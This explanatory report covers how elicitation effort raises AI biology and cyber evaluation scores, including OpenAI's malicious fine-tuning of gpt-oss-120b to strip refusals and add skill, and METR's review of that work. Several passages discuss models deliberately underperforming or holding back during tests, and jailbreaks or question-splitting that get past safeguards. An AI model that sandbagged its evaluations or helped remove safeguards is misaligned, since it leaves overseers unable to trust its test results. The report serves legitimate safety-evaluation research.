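# How much stronger elicitation raises biology and cyber evaluation scores, and who can repeat it after release

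## What a capability score measures and why effort changes it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do work that would help someone cause severe harm. Most of the models tested are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the fields covered include biology and computer security. Developers run these evaluations before they release a model, and some governments run them too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years.

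The simplest biology test is a set of questions. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge of the field. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% on it, and the best models overtook them in 2024. AISI also has models write complete laboratory procedures, which a grader marks from 1 to 10. A mark below 5 means the procedure is missing something it needs to work.

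Security tests differ mainly in length. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained puzzle that a model solves by recovering a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must chain many steps into a full attack. One AISI range imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model to finish it, a restricted preview that Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

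Developers use the scores to decide what to release and with which safeguards. OpenAI, for instance, tests its models against the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which a capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Governments want warning, and AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it tracks cyber progress to inform how they prepare and works with bodies that publish advice for businesses.

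### The elicitation gap

All of these scores depend on how much effort the evaluator put into elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: writing prompts that encourage planning, providing tools such as a command line or internet access, sampling several answers and choosing the best, and building a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of repeated steps. Evaluators can also train the model further.

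Default performance is the score of a model as its developer released it, in an ordinary test set-up. Maximised performance is the best score an evaluator reached after deliberate elicitation. The elicitation gap is maximised performance minus default performance on the same evaluation.

In one old example, a new scaffold raised a model's single-attempt score by 66 percentage points without any retraining. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) recounts that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

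Gaps are often smaller than that. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold. The gain has been smaller since then. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had started to matter less or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. On one philosophical account, a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Evaluators observe only performance, and elicitation is an attempt to bring performance up to competence. Further training can also add new competence. The difference between eliciting competence and adding it matters less when assessing misuse, because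 an attacker who can train a skill into a model has the skill either way.

### Why a failed test proves little

If a model recovers the hidden string, it can do that task in that set-up, provided the evaluator has ruled out a lucky guess or a memorised solution. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't do the task, because another prompt, a better tool or a week of training might have produced a success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited the best a model can do. Every maximised score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

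A model that has an ability can give exactly the same answers as a model that lacks it, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two unless the model cooperates. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) contains a formal proof along these lines. The concern is that a model might underperform on purpose. AISI found that some models could do this when told to, but saw none do it without being told to among the models it covered, all released no later than October 2025. A fully cooperative model can also score far below its best if the evaluator gives it a poor set-up.

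A model's failures still carry some information. Misuse depends on what people can get out of a model, which may be well short of everything latent in it. An evaluator who has tried harder than any likely attacker, with better access and tools, can therefore reasonably take some reassurance from a low score, and more reassurance the larger that advantage is.

A lower bound on test scores is also not a lower bound on harm. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions. It would probably score about the same on more questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from the set, so its success rate in real attacks could be higher or lower.

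### Four reasons for a low score

A model can fail a task because it refuses, lacks a tool, runs out of budget, or lacks the skill. Each cause requires a different kind of elicitation.

| Cause | What the evaluator sees | Elicitation that acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to attempt the task | Prompting or training that removes refusals |
| Missing tool | The model describes a search or a calculation that it has no means to carry out | Web access, a command line, specialist software, a better scaffold |
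| Budget | The work is sound but stops partway | A larger token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt), or more attempts |
| Missing skill | The model has tools and time and still gets the step wrong | Further training on related tasks |

A developer can avoid refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version that it has trained not to refuse. An important method for adding missing skills is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn reward.

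One cause of failure can hide another, since a model that refuses at the outset never reaches the step where it would have needed a database. AISI tested models on designing plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. With web search and bioinformatics software, the models learned to find and retrieve the sequences they needed. They still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order, which more browsing would probably not have fixed.

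The categories also overlap, and a scaffold can stand in for a skill that the model lacks. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding system around a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, and it found all 9 of the flaws they had planted. They then removed the hand-made parts, which included pattern detectors and a stock of ready exploits. Without those parts, the same model found none of the 9 flaws when judged by the crashes it could trigger, and 2 when judged by the lines of code it cited. A high score can therefore come largely from the software around a model. That is a reason for care in crediting the model, but an attacker who can build or copy the software can still use the whole system.

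### The arithmetic of refusal

Refusals have a simple effect on a score. Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks and succeeds on a share q of those it attempts. A refused task scores zero, so the overall score is

S = (1 − r)q.

With r = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the model attempts 40% of the tasks and solves half of them, for a score of 20%. Removing the refusals (r = 0) raises the score to 50%, an elicitation gap of 30 percentage points with no change in skill. If the model still refused 60% of the tasks, more skill could raise its score to 40% at most.

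The calculation assumes that the refused tasks are as easy for the model as the attempted ones, but they may be harder, since a model is more likely to refuse the most sensitive questions, and those could also be the hardest. If the model would solve only 20% of the refused tasks, its score without refusals is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 32%. The method used to remove refusals can also lower the score. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, cut accuracy on reasoning tasks by as much as 92%. An evaluator who uses a clumsy method lowers r and q together, and the resulting score can understate the model's capability about as badly as the refusals did.

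A refusal share of 0.6 is plausible. Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks to each of two models, asking for plainly harmful help. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 56.9% of them and GPT-4o refused 15.1%. These were jailbreak attempts, not capability tests, but they show how much r can differ between models of similar standing.

A published score of 20% could therefore come from a fairly able model that mostly refuses or from a weak model that never refuses. The reader needs r and the rest of the set-up to tell which. Researchers often omit these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. The paper argues that a capability claim without its set-up "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

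### An early estimate of what effort is worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put many kinds of improvement on one scale. For each improvement, they estimated how much more computing power a developer would have to use in initial training to get the same benefit. Suppose a model trained with an amount of compute C is given an improvement such as a web browser, and a model without the improvement would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. On a set of mathematical word problems, for instance, a 6-billion-parameter model with an added answer-checker beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the checker's compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

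Most of the techniques they surveyed gave gains of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. People often quote this as "5 to 20 times", which comes from Epoch AI's summary of the same title, though the summary also says "between 5x and 30x" further down. The shorthand is reasonable, but it leaves out a lot of variation. Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, gained more than twentyfold on factual questions but got no significant benefit in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

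The estimate also has little to do with biology or hacking. Davidson and colleagues used benmarks in areas such as factual knowledge, mathematics, coding and question answering, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. They ran no experiments and relied on published results from researchers who may have picked benchmarks that suited them. Some comparisons also involved large models with too little training for their size, which inflates the ratio. Davidson and colleagues said they had no great confidence in any single figure. The models were of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations, so the estimate is best read as evidence that cheap improvements could be large at the time. There is no way to convert it into points on a current biology or cyber evaluation.

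The cost may be more important. Further training typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, before wages. Many more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

### What changes on release

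A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still watch for abuse, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model if the tests missed something. Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start at a lower score than the one that would cause real concern. They added that a developer that monitors use and responds to what it finds might need a smaller buffer.

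An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once released. Copies are stored on machines the developer cannot see or control, so a repaired version helps only where users choose to install it. Anyone who removes the safeguards can also share the modified model with everyone else. Z.AI, which developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, releases open models itself.

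The default score is then a poor guide to risk, because outsiders can change the model. They can retrain it on harmful examples to disable its safeguards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, and evaluators still find it hard to judge how well any protection would hold up. A cautious evaluator should therefore set r to zero in the formula and ask how far q could rise. OpenAI accepted much of this when it released its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says testing should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, carried out before the release.

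Release also shrinks the evaluators' advantage over attackers, which made a model's failure on a test reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart argue that once the weights are public, attackers are in essentially the same position as the evaluators. Attackers also have more time. The developer can test only with the scaffolds and training methods available at the time, but the weights remain available for use with methods invented later, so the best score anyone has reached with the model can rise after release but cannot fall.

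Although everyone has equal access to released weights, Tse and colleagues observe that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from the most capable ones lies mainly with well-resourced groups. The meaning of OpenAI's words "reasonable" and "feasibly" depends on the same judgement about who the attacker is and what resources they have. A decision to release weights therefore rests on how large the elicitation gap is in biology and in cyber, and who outside the company that trained the model could close it.

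## How hard a pre-release test should try

An evaluator can always build another scaffold or train for another week, so they need a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to match the adversary by putting in at least as much skill, time and computing power as the people whose misuse the test should rule out. A developer worried about a lone amateur can stop much earlier than one worried about a state laboratory. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly for this purpose. It notes that malicious actors vary in technical ability, access to computing power and knowledge of the field, and that this knowledge affects both the prompts they write and how well they can judge the answers.

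A developer deciding whether to release a model wants an upper bound on what an attacker could get out of it. The highest score an evaluator can elicit is such a bound if the evaluator is better at elicitation than the attacker. Suppose a strong team works on a model for a month and reaches 45% on some test. A weaker attacker would probably get less than 45%, but a stronger one might get 60%. The score is therefore an upper bound only for some attackers, and a reader needs to know which ones.

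### People and models as adversaries

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get from a model through prompting, scaffolding or further training. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm the model might do if something it encounters in use triggers behaviour that the tests did not. The typical worry in the second case is a model that holds back during testing and acts differently afterwards.

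Tests for misuse by people and tests for misbehavior by the model itself use overlapping techniques but different stand-ins for the threat. For misuse, the developer hires a red team to play the attacker. For misbehavior, the developer builds a version of the model that behaves as badly as the real one plausibly could. In both cases, the stand-in has to be at least as dangerous as the attacker or model it replaces.

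Redwood considers the case of human attackers fairly simple as long as the model and its surroundings stay fixed, because the developer only has to compare the red team's labour and skills with the attackers'. Its example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone-wolf terrorists who might use the model and are probably more skilled individually.

The comparison gets much harder once methods improve. New scaffolds and training techniques can make an old model more dangerous, and Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". The developer of a closed model can deal with this by repeating the tests as new methods appear and responding if the scores rise. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers.

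Even a test that is only about human misuse has to deal with models that hold back, because hidden ability lowers its score too. Redwood discusses two remedies. One is to prompt a helpful-only model, which should remove any general reluctance to help with harmful tasks. The other is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. If the model holds back on the test tasks, it probably also does so on the training tasks, where holding back loses reward and training can correct it. This argument is weaker when the training tasks are few or differ a lot from the test tasks, because the model might then hold back only on the test.

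### What company frameworks and EU rules require

Several companies have put some form of the matching rule into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle severe risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluations should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". This means using the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Testers should also match their effort to the access outsiders will have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability.

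That text dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* that month to explain how it meets Californian and European law. The sentence about lower bounds appears there in nearly the same words.

The EU's version comes closest to a legal standard. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers of the most advanced models can sign as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in each risk scenario they consider, and to use techniques that are at least state of the art. They must also match the scaffolds and tools that ordinary users are likely to have.

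Under the code, evaluation teams should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for designing, running and analysing most evaluations.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific. It says Google will "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people are likely to build around the model. Google concedes that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it puts into assessing the danger. It makes an exception for the ability to speed up AI research, because it doubts that anyone will work much harder on that than a frontier AI company does. It has no similar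 reason for confidence about biology or hacking.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below the level of concern, according to the policy's change log (2026). In October 2024, the company replaced both figures with more general requirements, including one to match the efforts it expected from adversaries, because specific methods could go out of date. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The main text in force from July 2026 sets no standard for elicitation, although Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk.

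A well-worded policy doesn't guarantee good tests. Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It also finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so the teams wouldn't have to rush.

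Outsiders have little to check such promises against. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. They particularly criticized phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. They scored only written commitments, so a company with a vague framework may still test its models well. Several of the frameworks have also changed since. But a promise to "match the adversary" is just as hard to check if the company never says who the adversary is.

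### The adversary in the gpt-oss test

OpenAI said it had a determined attacker in mind when it tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would retrain the model first, so they retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves and measured how dangerous it could become. They called this malicious fine-tuning (MFT). A revised version of the study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

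They assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, including knowledge of machine learning, and access to good RL infrastructure. This adversary can collect expert data on harmful tasks and spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but cannot build a model of this standard from scratch. Further training typically used at most 1% of the original training compute, which Davidson and colleagues' estimates imply would be $500,000 for GPT-4. The adversary's computing budget is at least twice that.

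This last condition makes sense if the question is what the release adds, because a group that could train its own model like gpt-oss would gain little from downloading it. The assumed adversary depends on OpenAI for the expensive first stage of training but can do a great deal with the resulting model.

OpenAI then played the adversary with its own most effective RL methods and the training system it uses for its commercial reasoning models. The work had two parts:

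- **Removing refusals.** An extra round of RL rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's general abilities, as measured on a test of graduate-level science questions, held up.
- **Raising domain skill.** Further RL trained the model on relevant tasks with suitable tools. In biology it had a web browser and data that partly came from experts. In cybersecurity it worked in a command-line environment on CTF tasks.

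In the formula S = (1 − r)q, the first part brings r close to zero and the second tries to raise q. The two parts also require different kinds of attacker. Many people have removed refusals from open models and published the results, whereas the second part takes data, equipment and judgement. The second part can also happen without bad intentions. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could gain dangerous skill as a by-product of training for ordinary science or defensive security work.

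OpenAI left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk its framework tracks, because it thought the model was far from the High threshold there and further training was unlikely to change that.

### Comparison models

A score after MFT means little without something to compare it with. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how the model compared with what people could already use, and what stronger elicitation could add after the weights were released. They emphasized marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available, more than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after releasing weights. They compared the following models.

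| Model | Treatment | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No extra training | Default performance |
| gpt-oss-120b without refusals | Refusal removal only | An attacker who makes the model comply and stops there |
| gpt-oss-120b after MFT | Domain training with tools | The assumed adversary |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | No MFT | Open-weight models already available |
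| Perplexity Deep Research | No MFT | An open model that a company has adapted for web research |
| OpenAI o3 | Helpful-only version in biology, ordinary version in cyber | The most an attacker might get from a closed model |

Perplexity's product was a useful addition because it appeared to run on DeepSeek R1, so it gave some idea of how much browsing could help a rival open model. Wallace and colleagues also had human expert scores for biology, but not for cybersecurity.

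Attackers could reach OpenAI o3, a strong closed model, only through OpenAI's service. They might still get harmful help from it, either with a jailbreak or by splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. Testing a version that never refuses assumes that both methods work, which is why the study used helpful-only o3 as an upper reference. In cybersecurity, the ordinary o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so the helpful-only version would have made almost no difference.

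The comparison also helped show whether the retrained gpt-oss reached High. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields, so a model that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too. The retrained model did score below o3 overall, and MFT produced a clearer gain in biology than in cybersecurity.

The inference is reasonable, but o3 was not far below OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It had scored above the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used. By the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

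Helpful-only o3 also works better for judging absolute risk, the risk a model poses by itself, than marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers can already do. It suits absolute risk because OpenAI's framework calls for judging capability without refusals. For marginal risk, it overstates what attackers already have, since real users of o3 had to get past its safeguards and OpenAI could close their accounts. A new release then appears to add less risk than it does.

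The comparison with open models has the opposite bias. OpenAI did not maliciously fine-tune DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 because it lacked the capacity, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them and exaggerate gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues accept this and reasonably conclude that a rival that beats their model without this training is probably more capable. But when gpt-oss scores higher, the extra training may be the whole reason.

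### What OpenAI left untried

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum performance. Their training dataset was fairly small and covered the necessary skills unevenly. The cyber data, for example, included many cryptography puzzles but no zero-days (flaws in real software that its makers don't yet know about). If Redwood's argument is right, these gaps also make it harder to be sure that training has drawn out everything the model could do on the test.

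The scaffolds were simple as well, with little more than a browser or a command line. Other researchers have had better results with scaffolds that track progress and split a task among several copies of a model. Adding specialist software or combining gpt-oss with other models might also have helped.

OpenAI also did no new pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model gains most of its knowledge from text. It had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. RL is good at teaching a model to use knowledge it already has, but many harmful tasks depend on facts. Wallace and colleagues say that training the model on the filtered documents might have produced further gains.

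Most of the tests were proxy evaluations, which use harmless tasks to measure skills that a harmful project would also need. Some had error margins of several percentage points. The scores also leave out practical matters, such as how easy a model is to run and retrain, so an attacker could find one model more useful than another with the same scores.

### METR's review

OpenAI had outside experts critique the method before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss-120b. One was METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts and preliminary results from o4-mini, the OpenAI model on which the company had first tried MFT.

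OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned elicitation or extra evaluations, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The time limit ruled out slow work, such as collecting a large new set of expert data. It isn't directly comparable with the EU code's 20 days, because it applied to changes in a test that OpenAI had already designed.

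METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17. METR's table shows 8 implemented, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. METR counted the sixth urgent one as partly addressed, and including it would bring the total to 9.

METR's urgent recommendations visibly improved the study. METR asked who the low-resource attackers were supposed to be and what computing power, skills and data they had, and the published paper has a section on this. METR also asked for refusal rates before and after training, so that readers could tell refusals from lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for a model with only its refusals removed. Finally, METR requested graphs of how scores changed with more computing power at test time.

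Two more concerned ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR cared about it because it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so whether a model was rated High might depend heavily on it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, fixed it and reran the models. It also added training data closer to the skill being tested.

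The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". METR raised the matter again after publication, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

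This is a serious gap in the study, because how far elicitation can move a score matters for the decision only if we know the threshold. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds that don't change with each new model. As a compromise, it suggests that they update the thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

METR's independence was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it removed a comparison between the draft and the final paper because OpenAI considers drafts confidential.

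### Weak attackers, rich attackers and time

OpenAI tried much harder than it needed to for a test of what a weak attacker could do. Few people have a leading laboratory's RL system, and Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of the training data took more expertise than a novice would have. An amateur working alone would get less out of the model than they did. Overstating what an amateur could do is harmless when the result is reassuring, because if OpenAI's best methods leave the model below High, an amateur's will too. If the model had reached High, OpenAI would have had to ask how many people could repeat the work. A developer that ignored this question might withhold a useful model because of a danger that hardly anyone could bring about.

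But amateurs can get help from experts. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices, people with only a basic technical background whom a model might help to create a known biological threat. The adversary in the gpt-oss study is an expert with at least a million dollars to spend. That adversary matters for the novice threshold because an expert can retrain a model once and publish the weights for novices to download, as people have already done with versions of open models that never refuse. The test should therefore match the most capable group that might publish a modified model, including groups with no interest in causing harm.

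The upper limit on the adversary's resources is more important than it looks. METR notes that nobody asked it to consider actors with more resources than the one OpenAI had defined. Its example is a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights. Such a company might spend well over seven figures and still be unable to build a comparable model from scratch, so the argument that rich actors don't need gpt-oss wouldn't apply to it. We can't tell from the study how dangerous the start-up's model would be.

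Time is the bigger difficulty. Let E be the best score the evaluator reached, and let A(t) be the best score that any relevant attacker could reach t years after release. As methods improve, A(t) can rise, but it can't fall. With a closed model, E only has to stay above A(t) until the next round of tests, when the developer can measure E again and add safeguards if necessary. With open weights, one test has to cover the whole period T in which the model is still worth using for an attack. The condition becomes

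E + m ≥ A(T),

where m is an allowance for everything that outsiders will discover in the meantime. If E + m is still below the danger level, the release is safe by this standard.

Nobody knows how large m should be. Anthropic tried something similar with its sixfold buffer, but dropped it partly because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise figure. The limits that Wallace and colleagues admit suggest that m is above zero, since other people could later try larger datasets, better scaffolds and renewed pretraining. Computing may also get cheaper, which would let people with smaller budgets do the same training.

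OpenAI's framework commits it to watching for new elicitation techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. For gpt-oss, a reassessment could warn people of a danger, but OpenAI could not recall the released weights. Any allowance for later gains in elicitation therefore had to be in place at release, as a margin between the retrained model's scores and the High threshold, and OpenAI did not publish that threshold.

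## Biology scores after refusal removal, web browsing and extra training

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on eight sets of biology questions before and after malicious fine-tuning. Four sets came from its own risk testing and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. The largest gain by far came from getting the model to answer instead of refusing. Web browsing helped most where the answer was online, and extra biology training added a few points at most.

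### What the tests ask

OpenAI's own tests cover knowledge of how someone might create a biological threat and the practical skill of working out why an experiment failed.

| Test | Task | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix an error introduced into a published laboratory procedure (108 short-answer questions) | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions on things that people usually learn from colleagues or by trying | 80% |
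| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, marked against a rubric | about 20% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose failures in procedures that experts have used themselves and that are not online (52 questions) | 36.4% |

Whether a model appears to beat the experts can depend on which expert score is used. On the tacit-knowledge test, the experts' most common answers together scored 80%, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, according to OpenAI's model card. Every model that OpenAI tested scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. On ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues give 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card lists the same figure as a consensus score and gives 42% for the median expert. gpt-oss scored well below both figures.

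Three of SecureBio's tests ask the model to pick every correct statement from a list. This is harder than choosing one answer, since a random guess on a list of four statements would be right only one time in sixteen. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting virology experiments, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with selected dangerous pathogens, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers basic laboratory methods. Experts averaged 22% on the VCT, 31% on the HPCT and 33% on the MBCT, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The fourth test, World-Class Biology, asks for written answers on topics that only a handful of specialists know. Since gpt-oss cannot read images, OpenAI used only the 101 VCT questions that don't need them.

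### Willingness and skill

OpenAI reported scores after each of its three interventions, which shows roughly how much each contributed. The scores below are approximate percentages from Wallace and colleagues' charts.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Gryphon | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | Troubleshooting-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0 | 68 | 27 | 23 |
| Refusals removed | 63 | 67 | 23 | 24 |
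| Refusals removed, with browsing | 67 | 75 | 26 | 25 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 72 | 76 | 28 | 26 |

The released model refused every Gryphon question, so r = 1 in the formula S = (1 − r)q. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model scored about 63%, three times the expert score, without any training in biology. Removing refusals therefore accounts for about 63 points of the 72-point elicitation gap, and browsing and training account for the other 9.

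This split depends partly on the order of the steps, since browsing would have looked useless if OpenAI had added it first, but an attacker would have to follow the same order.

The released model rarely refused questions on the other three tests, so removing refusals could do little to raise its scores. Two scores moved by about a point. ProtocolQA fell by about four points, which might be a side effect of the training or just noise, since each question is worth almost a point.

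Browsing added about 8 points on tacit knowledge but only 1 on TroubleshootingBench. Some tacit-knowledge questions require finding out who wrote obscure papers, which a browser makes easier. TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't online, so there was less for the model to find. The gain on ProtocolQA was about 3 points, but OpenAI had blocked sites where the model could have looked up the original procedures, and a real attacker could visit those sites.

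OpenAI then focused much of its extra training on finding errors in laboratory procedures, because early experiments had shown that its models trailed the experts most at this. The training added about 3 points on ProtocolQA and 1 on TroubleshootingBench. One TroubleshootingBench question is worth almost 2 points, so even the whole rise from 23% to 26% equals a question or two and may be noise.

Protocol debugging therefore remained the weak point. The final ProtocolQA score of about 28% was 14 points below the median expert and 26 below the stricter baseline. The study doesn't show whether gpt-oss lacked a skill that this kind of training doesn't easily add, or whether the training data were too small and narrow, so an attacker with better data might do better.

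The high Gryphon score is hard to interpret. An AI model marked the answers, although OpenAI checked its marks against those of a biosecurity expert, and long answers that mention everything may score well on this kind of rubric. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 also scored between about 67% and 77%, without browsing or extra training. Every strong model gets about three times the expert score, so the test can no longer do much to tell those models apart.

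Refusal removal may matter more as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The resulting gain in dangerous biochemical and cyber capability grew with model size. This may be because removing refusals adds rq to the score in the formula. If a small and a large model refuse equally often, the large one gains more because it knows more.

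### Why majority voting did not help

OpenAI also tried using more computing power on each question through consensus@k, in which the model answers a question k times independently and submits its most common answer. Raising k did not improve the score on the tacit-knowledge test.

Taking a majority vote over a model's repeated answers corrects random slips, but not mistakes that the model makes most of the time. For example, a model might score 75% on a test with two options per question. If it has a 75% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over three answers raises its expected score to 84%, and a vote over fifteen raises it to 98%.

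Now suppose that the model has learned the right answer to 75 of the questions and a wrong answer to the other 25. It is right 96% of the time on the first group and 12% of the time on the second. One attempt still scores

75 × 0.96 + 25 × 0.12 = 75.

With enough votes, the model gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong. Its score is still 75% because voting fixes 3 mistakes in the first group but removes the 3 lucky answers in the second.

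The flat result suggests that gpt-oss mostly repeated the same errors across attempts on this test. The 8-point gain from browsing fits this explanation, since a web page can supply a fact the model lacks and asking again can't.

The result covers only one multiple-choice test, and extra computing can help on others. In OpenAI's model card, the released gpt-oss-120b scores 67% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at its lowest reasoning setting and 80% at its highest. The biology tests already used the highest setting. Extra computing could also help an attacker who can recognise a right answer, because they would need only one success among many attempts, but checking an answer in biology can take weeks of laboratory work.

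### How gpt-oss compared with other models

The fully trained gpt-oss beat the helpful-only o3 on only one of OpenAI's four tests, tacit knowledge, and by one point. It scored slightly lower than o3 on Gryphon and clearly lower on the two debugging tests, where o3 scored about 39% on ProtocolQA and 32% on TroubleshootingBench. o3 still scored below the experts on both, so no model in the study matched them at debugging.

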